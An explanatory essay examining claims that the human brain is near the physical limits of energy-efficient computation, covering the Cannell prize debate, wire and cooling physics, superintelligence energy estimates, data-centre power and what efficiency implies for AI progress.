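Frank later commented on the simulation. The statement Cannell had quoted from him was about conventional designs, which erase a bit by discarding its signal energy. Frank wrote that it is possible in theory to get closer to k_B T ln 2, but usually by working more slowly, and that most analyses ignore the energy the control mechanism needs. Cannell's 1 eV is therefore a reasonable engineering limit for irreversible chips, but not a thermodynamic limit.

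### Charge carriers at a synapse

Cannell assumes that a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by a stored weight with a precision of up to 8 bits. If the signal consists of N charges that move independently, its noise follows the square-root rule, and b bits of precision take

N = 2^(2b)

charges. For 8 bits that is 65,536, which he rounds to 100,000. At 0.1 eV each, one multiplication uses 10,000 eV, or 1.6 × 10^-15 J. A brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic operations a second would then need roughly 0.1 to 1 watt for them.

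That minimum is 540,000 times the Landauer bound at body temperature, close to Yudkowsky's figure of half a million. The two men therefore largely agree on how much more energy than k_B T ln 2 a synapse uses, but disagree about whether it needs to use that much.

In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Yudkowsky asked how a synapse that moves some 10,000 transmitter molecules and thousands of ions per spike could be anywhere near the physical limit. Cannell replied that a synapse does far more than pass on one bit, since it also stores a weight, decodes the timing of spikes, multiplies, and adjusts the weight as it learns. Yudkowsky answered that none of this explained why those operations need 10,000 molecules.

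DaemonicSigil pointed out that physics doesn't require the multiplication to be analogue. A digital multiplier that erases both 8-bit inputs loses at least 0.02 eV for each of the 16 bits, or 0.32 eV in total, which is about 30,000 times less than Cannell's figure. But the circuit could only get near this minimum by handling all its intermediate results reversibly.

Cannell is right that, among irreversible machines, going digital would save little energy at 8 bits. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier, built like the 4-bit circuit that Ho and colleagues counted, has about 1,800 transistors. Suppose that each transistor also drives ten short stretches of wire, as Cannell assumes for GPUs, and that each transistor and each stretch of wire loses 1 eV when it switches. One multiplication then uses about 2,000 eV if a tenth of these parts switch and about 20,000 eV if all of them do. Cannell's figure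 of 10,000 eV lies within that range.

His choice of 8 bits is harder to defend. He notes that artificial neural networks need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well, and that measurements of synapse size in the hippocampus suggest about 5. At 5 bits, a synapse would need 1,024 charges, 64 times fewer than at 8. Cannell says that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but he expects the few precise ones to dominate the average energy.

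He also told Yudkowsky that learning determines how precise a stored weight must be, because the weight must add up many small, noisy changes. He thought 4 bits or slightly fewer were enough for using the weight. But a synapse uses its weight at every event, and 4 bits take only 256 charges, or about 26 eV. By that reasoning, the minimum energy for most of a synapse's work is about 400 times lower than the one in his essay.

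As further support, Cannell notes that about 100,000 ions enter the receiving cell in a typical transmission. Attwell and Laughlin's figures agree if the average includes spikes that release nothing. But the ions do not move independently, because each channel admits thousands at a time. A release that lets in 400,000 ions opens perhaps 50 to 100 channels, which give about 3 bits by the square-root rule. The cell needs this many ions to shift the voltage of its large membrane, and a smaller device could use fewer.

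### Wires as rows of tiles

Cannell expects wires to use at least as much energy as computation in both chips and brains, so his case relies heavily on how he models a wire. He treats it as a row of tiles, each about 1 nanometre long, the wavelength of a 1 eV electron. Moving a bit across each tile dissipates the energy of one bit. At 1 eV per tile, a millimetre of wire uses 160 femtojoules (fJ) to carry one bit, which he rounds to 100 fJ. At 0.1 eV, with elaborate error correction, he expects about 10 fJ.

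He then calculates that the brain's billion metres of axons and dendrites, carrying 10 bits a second at 10^-19 J per bit per nanometre, would use 1 watt. Published estimates of the power the brain uses for signalling are within about a factor of ten of this, so he concludes that its wiring is nearly as efficient as its layout permits.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, rejected the tiles in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). In standard theory, a wire's electrical behaviour depends on its resistance, capacitance and inductance per unit length, not on the wavelength of its electrons. Byrnes considers a wire 100 micrometres long whose voltage at one end rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. The signal crosses the wire in about a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together. The parts of the wire never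 hold different bits, so no states merge and the Landauer bound does not apply.

Chip wires do lose energy, because a circuit has to charge and drain them. Their capacitance is about 2 × 10^-13 farads per millimetre, so at 1 volt each charge or discharge loses

½CV² = ½ × (2 × 10^-13 F) × (1 V)² = 10^-13 J,

or 100 fJ per millimetre. This is Cannell's figure, without any tiles. A comment on Byrnes's post gives a slightly lower measured capacitance for Intel's 14-nanometre process, which makes the loss 75 fJ.

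Cannell's model and the standard formula predict the same energy at 1 volt, so the model's agreement with real chips cannot favour either theory, although Cannell took it as strong evidence for his model. The predictions differ at lower voltages, because a capacitor's energy falls with the square of the voltage, while a single electron's energy falls only in proportion to it. The table compares the predictions for the axons in Merkle's and Lennie's estimates.

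| Line | Voltage | ½CV² per millimetre | One electron per nanometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip wire | 1 V | 100 fJ | 160 fJ |
| Chip wire | 0.7 V | 49 fJ | 110 fJ |
| Chip wire | 0.1 V | 1 fJ | 16 fJ |
| Axon with myelin | 0.11 V | 5.4 fJ | 18 fJ |
| Bare axon, 0.3 µm wide | 0.11 V | 57 fJ | 18 fJ |

The tile model gives both axons the same value, but in the standard formula they differ tenfold, because bare membrane stores more charge.

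Another commenter traced the tiles to a 2012 paper by Ralph Cavin, Victor Zhirnov and a colleague. They imagined a processor packed as densely as possible, in which each switch must deliver its output to about four neighbours. A single electron spread along the short connecting wire may not be found where a neighbour needs it, so the switch has to send several. Counting one unit of energy per tile reproduces their result. For long wires, they used the ordinary capacitance formula.

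Cannell replied that he regretted calling his limit fundamental. He described it instead as a trade-off between energy, size and speed for very small devices that lose their signal energy. He still thought it significant that evolution and engineering had produced similar energies per nanometre with different materials.

Byrnes's account suggests another reason for the similarity. A transistor needs about half a volt to switch reliably despite thermal noise. Ion channels are subject to the same noise, but they can work at a tenth of a volt because their sensors carry several charges. In both cases, the wire has to carry the voltage that the switch needs.

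The signal alone would need much less voltage. Byrnes calculates that 0.7 millivolts would be 20 times the thermal noise on a typical line. Since energy grows as the square of the voltage, a wire at half a volt uses about half a million times more energy than the signal needs. To lower the wire's voltage, engineers could put a tiny voltage converter at each transistor, or use mechanical switches whose moving arms carry hundreds of electron charges and so respond to a weaker signal. Byrnes thinks such devices are physically sound but doesn't expect to see them in commercial chips soon.

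The saving would be much smaller for the short wires that make up most of a chip. The thermal noise on a wire that holds a charge is √(k_B T/C), which is 9 millivolts for the 240 nanometres of wire per transistor in an H100. With Byrnes's margin of 20, the signal would need 0.19 volts, and lowering it from 0.7 volts would cut the signal energy by a factor of 14. A wire 1 millimetre long would need only 2.9 millivolts with the same margin, which would cut the energy by a factor of about 59,000. The signal energy would then be 200 k_B T in both wires. The tile model is wrong here because noise sets a minimum energy for each signal, whatever the length of the wire.

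### A cable far below the predicted loss

A participant called spxtr, who works in nanoelectronics, tested the tile model on a coaxial cable that engineers can buy. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces the calculation. The cable weakens a 5-gigahertz signal by 10.9 decibels over 100 metres, so of 1 watt sent in, about 0.08 watts arrive and 0.92 turn into heat. Thermal noise in the cable at 100 °C is about 2.5 × 10^-11 watts. Shannon's formula then gives the most information the cable could carry:

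(5 × 10^9 Hz) × log₂(1 + 0.08/(2.5 × 10^-11)) ≈ 1.6 × 10^11 bits a second.

Dividing the heat by this rate and by the length gives about 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre, over 150 times less than the 10 fJ at the bottom of Cannell's range. Noise ten or a hundred times stronger would raise the loss only to about 0.07 fJ.

The calculation assumes a perfect receiver. Cannell replied that real cable equipment uses 1 to 5 fJ, which is still below his own range. Signal Integrity Journal's *How Interconnects Work* provides an independent check, using a copper link on a circuit board. A 1-volt signal delivers 10 milliwatts to the line, and the link carries 112 billion bits a second, so each bit takes 89 fJ over the whole link. If such a link is longer than 9 millimetres, each bit takes less than 10 fJ per millimetre.

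Cannell answered that he had never meant his limit to apply to every kind of wire, and that his essay exempts signals sent as waves. The cable is also a couple of centimetres thick, which is far too thick for a chip. It shows that moving electrons in ordinary copper doesn't take a fixed amount of energy per nanometre, but it doesn't show how to build a better short wire.

Light has a similar drawback. An optical link loses little energy along the way but uses some to convert the signal at each end. Cannell cites a product that uses 5 picojoules per bit, which is less than a wire uses at 100 fJ per millimetre only if the distance is more than 5 centimetres. Byrnes points to a Berkeley design study that aims for 1 fJ per bit, which would reduce that distance to 10 micrometres. Cannell estimates that even replacing all wires longer than 100 micrometres might only halve the energy that chips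 spend on wiring.

### Speed, size and cooling

Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while computers run at about a billion cycles a second. Cannell thinks brains are slow because running faster takes more power. If the energy per operation stays the same, a brain that uses 10 watts at 1 kilohertz would use 10 kilowatts at 1 megahertz and 10 megawatts at 1 gigahertz. He estimates that a transistor circuit at the brain's voltages could still run at megahertz rates, so low voltage alone does not explain the slowness.

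With a fixed amount of power, a larger memory has to run more slowly. Cannell argues that a learning machine should still have a large memory, because it needs to store its experience. He estimates that a person takes in about 10^15 bits in a lifetime, and that 2 × 10^14 synapses can store the same amount at 5 bits each. The match depends on how much one assumes the brain compresses its input. His lifetime estimate works out to about a million bits a second, but the cones of one eye supply over a thousand times as much.

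Cannell concludes that no machine on ordinary hardware could think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. Requiring the same clock rate greatly weakens this conclusion, because a machine with more power can run at a higher one. Cannell accepts this, and wrote during the debate that raw speed would probably be the greatest effect of digital minds. One reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* made a similar objection about size, suggesting that a superintelligence could build a brain as big as a factory.

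Heat is also Cannell's reason why a brain could not be much smaller. He estimates that the material parts of a brain would fit into a tenth of its present radius, or at the extreme a hundredth. He then treats the brain as a black body, an object that loses heat only by radiating it. The power P that a black body radiates from an area A is

P = σAT⁴,

where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per K⁴. Shrinking the radius tenfold cuts the area a hundredfold, so at the same power the temperature rises by √10, or 3.16. Cannell starts from 10 watts and 0.01 square metres, which gives about 90 °C, hot enough to kill a brain without active cooling. He puts the temperature at 1,180 K for a tenth of the radius and 3,750 K for a hundredth.

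The area is too small. A sphere with the volume of a human brain has a surface of about 0.06 square metres and would radiate 10 watts at 234 K, or −39 °C. More importantly, as a commenter on DaemonicSigil's first post objected, blood cools a brain and a heat sink cools a chip. Neither relies on radiation, so the black-body formula is almost irrelevant to both.

The commenter also argued that shrinking the device might not raise its temperature at all. If wires use most of the power, halving the radius halves the power. The surface area falls to a quarter, but heat has half as far to travel, so the flow of heat out of the device also halves. Cannell replied that there is a limit to how much heat a given amount of coolant can carry away, and that he expected the total heat removed to fall with the surface area.

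Data on actual coolants support the commenter. A 20-watt brain shrunk to a hundredth of its radius would give off about 350 watts per square centimetre. In an experiment, water in fine silicon channels removed 790 watts per square centimetre, more than twice as much. If the shrunken brain conducted heat like silicon, its centre would be only about 8 °C hotter than its surface. Living tissue conducts heat some 300 times less well, so a biological brain of that size would overheat without vessels inside it to carry heat away, but this limit comes from the tissue and doesn't apply to every possible device.

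Cooling does restrict speed. The table applies Cannell's power figures to a machine the size of a human brain, cooled by water that warms by 50 °C as it flows through.

| Clock rate | Power | Heat per square centimetre of surface | Water needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 10 W | 0.02 W | 0.05 ml a second |
| 1 MHz | 10 kW | 17 W | 48 ml a second |
| 1 GHz | 10 MW | 17,000 W | 48 litres a second |

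The heat from a thousandfold increase in speed looks manageable, since an H100 chip already gives off 86 watts per square centimetre. A millionfold increase would require pumping 48 litres of cooling water a second through a 1.3-litre object, which isn't feasible. The machine would have to be spread over a larger volume, so its signals would have to travel farther.

### The prize and the organiser's change of mind

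Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had offered the $250 prize in 2023 because Cannell's analysis impressed him and he could not check it. He promised to reward whoever deepened the technical debate, whether or not they were right. At first he found DaemonicSigil's objections unconvincing because they seemed to rely on exotic reversible machines that Cannell's essay had excluded.

The contest drew over a hundred detailed comments. In July 2023 Oldenziel named four winners, DaemonicSigil, spxtr, Byrnes and Ege Erdil, who had pushed both sides to state exactly where they disagreed and had first suggested testing the model on a cable. Each received $150, paid by Oldenziel, Eli Tyre and Cannell himself.

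Oldenziel once gave a talk on Cannell's view but later became much more sceptical of it. He thought the tile model was probably invalid, or at least needed to be stated more explicitly and peer reviewed. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. Oldenziel calls himself a layman in these subjects, so his change of mind adds little evidence beyond the calculations that persuaded him.

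### The claim for conventional machines

During the debate, Cannell agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". He thought Yudkowsky must have meant conventional machines too, because an argument about pumping ions concerns how well biology uses its own materials. But the sentence Cannell quotes from Yudkowsky compares the brain with the thermodynamic limit and doesn't mention any type of machine.

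A conventional machine cannot be six orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain. Cannell points out that a brain a million times more efficient would perform its 10^15 synaptic operations a second on 10 microwatts. Each operation would use 10^-20 J, enough to erase three bits. An irreversible circuit needs more energy than that to multiply two 8-bit numbers, since discarding the two inputs alone erases 16 bits.

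A machine that computed reversibly between inputs could come close to Yudkowsky's figure. At DaemonicSigil's 0.32 eV per multiplication, 10^15 multiplications a second would use about 50 microwatts. The brain uses 20 watts, about 400,000 times as much. This estimate leaves out the energy for control, memory and error correction, and nobody knows how much a real machine would need for them.

Cannell's figure of about ten is also doubtful, even for conventional machines. Part of his evidence is that GPUs perform about as many operations as a brain on 30 times the power, and that GPUs are only 10 to 100 times above their limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 is about 200 times above its limit. Their limit for silicon, converted to 8-bit numbers by their square rule, is about 1.2 × 10^15 operations per joule. The brain achieves 5 × 10^13 if it performs 10^15 operations a second, and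 5 × 10^12 if it performs 10^14, the low end of Cannell's range. A conventional chip at the silicon limit would then be between 23 and 235 times as efficient as the brain.

That limit leaves out the energy for moving data, which would reduce the chip's advantage. Cannell's conclusion may therefore hold for a machine that must store 10^15 bits and process one stream of experience, but he has not shown that it holds for arithmetic in general.

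### Reversible and superconducting hardware

The larger gains would require hardware that barely exists. Cannell lists several reasons for doubt. Reversible circuits take up more space, run more slowly, need different algorithms, and let errors build up until something erases them, which takes energy. Conventional logic removes small errors at every step by restoring each signal to full strength. The extra time and memory that reversible computing needs are well understood in theory, and *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* describes decades of papers, beginning with Bennett's in 1973, that refine the trade-off between them.

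DaemonicSigil thought Cannell dismissed superconductors too quickly, since some carry current without resistance at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Cannell replied that superconducting circuits are large. Most existing ones also use materials that must be cooled with liquid helium. In 2021 Christopher Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University described a four-bit processor with more than 20,000 superconducting junctions, which switch gradually to avoid losing their signal energy. Each junction used about 1.4 × 10^-21 J per operation at 4.2 K. This is less than the Landauer bound at room temperature but 35 times the bound at 4.2 K, and the energy for cooling would bring the total to 10^-19 J even with an ideal refrigerator. The largest helium plants use about three or four times as much energy as an ideal refrigerator, and small coolers use at least ten times as much.

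Silicon chips can recover energy too. Vaire Computing, a company that Frank joined, reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of the energy used by a simple arithmetic circuit. The result is useful because the chip needs no extreme cooling, but it is still far from a processor that uses a hundredth of the energy. Frank wrote in a comment on DaemonicSigil's simulation that a lot of work remains before these ideas are practical.

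## What the limits imply for machine intelligence

If ordinary chips used too much energy to match a brain, machine intelligence might have to wait for chips that recover most of their energy, which are far from practical. Stiefel and Coggan (2023) calculate in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that a superintelligence, a machine much more intelligent than any person, would need hundreds of times the generating capacity of the United States, even on their optimistic assumptions. Cannell's claim about the brain's efficiency leads him to the milder conclusion that AI will improve more slowly once it reaches human level.

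### An equation for superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan multiply four terms:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s.

E_brain is the power of one human brain, which they put at 12 watts. The term f is how many times as much energy a computer needs to do a brain's work. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must match, and s is the factor by which it must surpass them. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours, and they want the machine to stand to people as people stand to apes. With 8 billion people and an f of 2.7 × 10^13, the result is

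12 W × (2.7 × 10^13) × (8 × 10^9) × 3 = 7.8 × 10^24 W.

Even a machine that had to surpass only one person would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the roughly 1.2 × 10^12 watts that the United States could generate in 2022.

The value of f is larger than the other three terms multiplied together, so the conclusion depends mainly on how f was derived. Stiefel and Coggan derived it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain down to the molecules in its cells. A supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts for more than 8 hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one second of human thought would take 2.7 gigawatts for 8 hours, or 7.8 × 10^13 J, while the brain itself uses 12 J.

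Dividing the two gives an f of 6.5 × 10^12, about a quarter of the published value. The values differ because Stiefel and Coggan give the brain's advantage in power as 9 × 10^8, but 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 2.25 × 10^8.

A factor of four hardly matters here. The bigger problem is that f measures the energy needed to imitate a brain's biology, which may be far more than the energy needed to do what a brain does. The same method can make brains look very inefficient. A person who takes 20 seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers uses 400 J, about 6 × 10^14 times as much as an H100 uses for a 16-bit multiplication. That ratio doesn't mean brains are too inefficient to be intelligent.

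Stiefel and Coggan expected this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's biology, but argue that it must somehow carry out the same amount of computation. They compare this to a car and an ox, which differ but must do the same work to pull a cart a given distance. The comparison counts against their own estimate, because they estimated the energy needed to simulate a brain, which corresponds to simulating the ox rather than pulling the cart.

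They also accept that a machine that reproduced the brain's functions without its biological detail might use a thousandth of the energy, but leave this saving out of the published calculation. If the calculation included the saving and the corrected f, a machine three times as capable as one person would need 230 gigawatts, about a fifth of US generating capacity in 2022.

The preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), did include the saving in its optimistic case, which came to 10^13 watts. Its main case assumed that 1% of people plan and coordinate human affairs and spend a tenth of their lives doing so, which makes G 8 million instead of 8 billion. It also treated the simulation as ten times slower than it was. Both of its results are about a hundred times lower than the published ones, although the two versions use the same simulation.

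### The equation with current hardware

The term f combines the number of operations needed to do a brain's work with the energy a computer uses for each operation. The Blue Brain figures imply 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP for one second of human thought, which is 420 million times Carlsmith's central estimate of what would be enough to match a brain. They also imply 5.4 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, compared with 1.6 × 10^12 for a 100-megawatt site of Rubin GPUs running at NVIDIA's peak 16-bit rate.

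The table keeps Stiefel and Coggan's 12 watts and their factor of 3. Its last three rows use Carlsmith's range for the brain and the Rubin site.

| Basis for f | f | Power to surpass one person | Power to surpass 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, as published | 2.7 × 10^13 | 970 TW | 7.8 × 10^12 TW |
| Simulation, corrected | 6.5 × 10^12 | 230 TW | 1.9 × 10^12 TW |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 5,200 | 190 kW | 1,500 TW |
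| 10^15 FLOP/s | 52 | 1.9 kW | 15 TW |
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 0.5 | 19 W | 0.15 TW |

Even with the highest of the three brain counts, f is five billion times smaller than the published value. Nearly all of the change comes from replacing the detailed biological simulation with an estimate of the computing that would be enough for the brain's tasks. Better hardware accounts for little of it, because such a simulation may need 64-bit numbers, and the Rubin site performs only 2.4 times as many 64-bit operations per joule as the Blue Brain machine.

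The last three rows are based on arithmetic at peak rates and leave out most of the energy for moving data. Cannell's figure for fetching the weights of a brain-sized network is 300 kilowatts. Tripling it to match s would add 0.9 megawatts to the figures for surpassing one person. The total would still be about 1 megawatt at most, a small part of what a large data centre uses.

At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, surpassing all of humanity would still take 15 terawatts, more than ten times US generating capacity, or 1.7 terawatts with 4-bit arithmetic. But G counts every brain in full, although billions of people each learn to walk and speak, and much of their thinking repeats what others have thought. Counting only the preprint's 8 million people reduces the 15 terawatts to 15 gigawatts. AI data centres already had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's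 *AI energy use*, a collection of estimates by a research institute that tracks computing trends.

The factor s could be wrong in either direction. Brain size is a poor guide to ability, as elephants show. Takahashi argues that surpassing people could take more than a proportional increase in power, because the computing needed for many problems grows exponentially with their size. Each further gain in a machine's ability to predict events may therefore require several times as much computing as the last.

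Thermodynamics sets no limit anywhere near the result of Stiefel and Coggan, who say that the basic thermodynamics of computation make a superintelligence unlikely. Sandberg cites a simple neural model in which the network loses about one bit of information per spike. If each of 10^11 neurons spiked once a second, erasing those bits at the Landauer bound would take less than a nanowatt. Real machines will need far more power for engineering reasons.

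Sandberg was answering an earlier version of the argument. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that chips would take about 120 years to match the brain's energy efficiency. Sandberg calculated that 10 terawatts could power 4 × 10^20 operations a second on typical computers of the time, more than most estimates for the brain. He objected that people can get any energy figure they want by choosing how many operations to assume.

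### Data centres measured in brains

Data centres of all kinds use around 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). In 2025 they used about 485 terawatt-hours, an average of 55 gigawatts, which is as much power as 2.8 billion human brains use. The biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic use. It has about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for its computing hardware, equal to the power of 52 million brains, although a site does not always run at full capacity.

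These comparisons cover only power. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, and the rest goes to other equipment and cooling. A brain likewise depends on a body that uses about five times as much energy as the brain alone.

Data centres also provide a test of Stiefel and Coggan's f. If one second of human thought took 7.8 × 10^13 J, New Carlisle at full power could support only one part in 75,000 of a human brain, or about 1.3 million neurons, as many as ten fruit flies have. Yet AI systems at similar sites answer questions and write software. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. A computer therefore does not need to match a brain's biological complexity to answer questions or write software.

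Stiefel and Coggan would not accept this as evidence of human-like intelligence. They do not count writing text or navigating a maze, and require a machine to show the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. That definition is reasonable, but it cannot support their initial assumption that such abilities need as much computation as a detailed simulation.

The AI models available in 2026 still do some kinds of work less well than people. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Limited energy is unlikely to be the main reason. A site with New Carlisle's capacity, filled with Rubin GPUs, could do the arithmetic of about 17,000 brains if each brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, or 1.7 million if each performs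 10^15. However, a single model uses only part of a site and may have less memory than a brain. The results so far show that many valuable abilities do not require the brain's efficiency, but we don't yet know how much computing the missing abilities will take.

### Energy per task

*More than MACs* (2025) compares people and language models by the energy they use per word. People usually speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 J per word. For the models, the paper uses published measurements of energy per token on NVIDIA GPUs and assumes two tokens per word. The models used much less than 6 J per word.

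This comparison combines two separate estimates and does not test people and models on the same task. The human figure includes everything the brain does during speech, such as seeing and controlling the body, while the figure for the models covers only generating text. Neither figure includes training. Counting only the extra watt the brain uses during a demanding mental task lowers the human figure to 0.3 J per word. The small model that Appuswamy and colleagues ran on an L4 GPU used about 1.3 J per word when serving one user and 0.1 J when serving 64.

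Energy per word is also a poor guide to how much energy harder tasks use, because a model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) finds that on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, a problem-solving response took 4,625 J on average, 25 times as much as a conversational reply. Each token in a long output also takes more energy because the GPU has to keep more text in memory.

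The next table converts such figures into how long a 20-watt brain could run on the same energy. The chat, reasoning and agent figures come from *TokWatt* (2026), a database of published estimates. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, often using other software.

| AI task | Energy | Equivalent brain time | Share of development included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational reply, B200 GPUs | 185 J | 9 seconds | No |
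| Short chat answer | 1,200 J | 1 minute | No |
| Message to a free chatbot (Ostrovsky) | 2,200 J | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Problem-solving response, B200 GPUs | 4,625 J | 4 minutes | No |
| Reasoning answer | 17,000 J | 14 minutes | No |
| Task given to an agent | 540,000 J | 7.5 hours | No |

If an agent completes a task that would take a programmer a full working day, it uses about as much energy as the programmer's brain. If the task would take the programmer only 20 minutes, the agent uses more than 20 times as much energy as the brain. If we count the programmer's whole body, which uses about 100 watts, the agent and the programmer use equal energy on a task that would take the programmer an hour and a half.

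The agent figure is the least certain. TokWatt has only one source for it and gives a range of 60 to 290 watt-hours (3 to 14.5 hours of brain time). Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* gives the same value and range and explains the calculation. A set of prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to a model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens and used an estimated 170 kilowatt-hours of data-centre electricity. That averages about 150 watt-hours per prompt, but another user's prompts could require far more or far less work.

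Including training changes the comparison. Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent leading model takes about 10^26 FLOP. At the H100's peak efficiency of 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, that requires at least 7 × 10^13 J, about 5,700 times what a human brain uses in its first 20 years. Final training runs account for less than a quarter of the computing that companies in Epoch AI's data use for research and development, so the total energy for research and development would be at least four times higher.

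But a company can copy a trained model, whereas every person has to learn separately. If a billion people shared one model, each user's share of the energy used to develop it would be about 290,000 J, or what a brain uses in four hours. Training can therefore take thousands of times as much energy as educating one person and still add little to each use.

### Does an efficient brain mean slower progress?

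Cannell argued that the brain's efficiency affects how much AI could gain from better hardware after reaching human level. If the brain is a million times less efficient than physics allows, engineers who built a machine as efficient as a brain could still improve its hardware a millionfold. Cannell thought this would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace, and much less if AI sped up the research. But if the brain is already close to the limit for conventional machines, AI that matched its efficiency could not gain much more from better chips.

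The calculation depends strongly on the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) implies about 41 years for a millionfold gain and 7 years for a tenfold one. Takahashi adds that AI might not shorten this by much, because new hardware requires physical experiments, which take time however fast the designer thinks. Better chips may therefore be a slow route beyond human level even if the brain is far from the physical limit.

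Better algorithms offer a faster route. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates of how quickly new methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed for training halves every 8 months, Gundlach and colleagues infer a threefold improvement each year from the prices of openly available models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses fourfold. At a threefold rate, a millionfold gain would take less than 13 years. The estimates measure somewhat different things, and no one knows how long such gains can continue, but programs can still be made to use fewer operations when the energy per operation has reached its limit.

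Cannell argues that the brain's algorithms are also efficient, noting that engineers made great progress by building networks that resemble the brain's. But the brain's slow neurons limit which algorithms it can use. A person who recognises an image in a tenth of a second can use only about a hundred sequential steps, while a processor can take a hundred million in that time. An algorithm that needs many sequential steps but few operations in total could therefore suit a chip but be useless to a brain.

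Sandberg notes that some methods of calculating a network's weights need information from the whole network at once. Brains probably cannot use these methods directly, because a synapse can use only the information available nearby. He also cites a program that learned to complete word analogies from 1.6 billion text snippets in 85 minutes, years faster than a child. Such programs are narrow, but they show that a machine can sometimes reach the same result by a different and much shorter process. He therefore treats the brain's energy use as proof that a system this efficient can exist, and expects other systems could be far more or less efficient at the same tasks.

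A machine can also use more power than a brain. By Ostrovsky's figures, the average US electricity price is roughly $0.15 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. A machine that matched a person on 2 kilowatts, 100 times the brain's power, would use about $2,600 to $3,500 of electricity a year, far less than most American salaries. The electricity bill would approach a well-paid professional's salary only at about 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times the brain's power. Hardware would add to the cost, but a machine clearly does not need to be as efficient as a brain to be worth running.

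Cannell accepts much of this. He estimated that 1,000 GPUs could hold one brain-sized network and run 1,000 copies of it on about 1 megawatt, or 1 kilowatt per copy. He objects that adding GPUs produces more copies but does not make any copy run faster, because each GPU can move only a limited amount of data per second. Even so, a site with New Carlisle's capacity could run about a million copies. They could share what they learned and work around the clock, which might speed up research considerably even if efficiency did not improve.

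Companies are adding power faster than they are improving efficiency. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity of a single AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record power capacity has doubled every ten months. Computing capacity therefore grows 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so computing per watt improves by about 43% a year, close to the long-term rate for chips. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the growth in computing capacity comes from using more power.

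That growth cannot continue for long. If the record kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's level, in eight and a half years one site would need as much power as the entire United States could generate in 2022. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, will have about 2,263 megawatts when completed in 2028. As new power becomes harder to obtain, efficiency will matter more. The physical limits of conventional chips could then slow AI in the way Cannell expects, unless better algorithms compensate.
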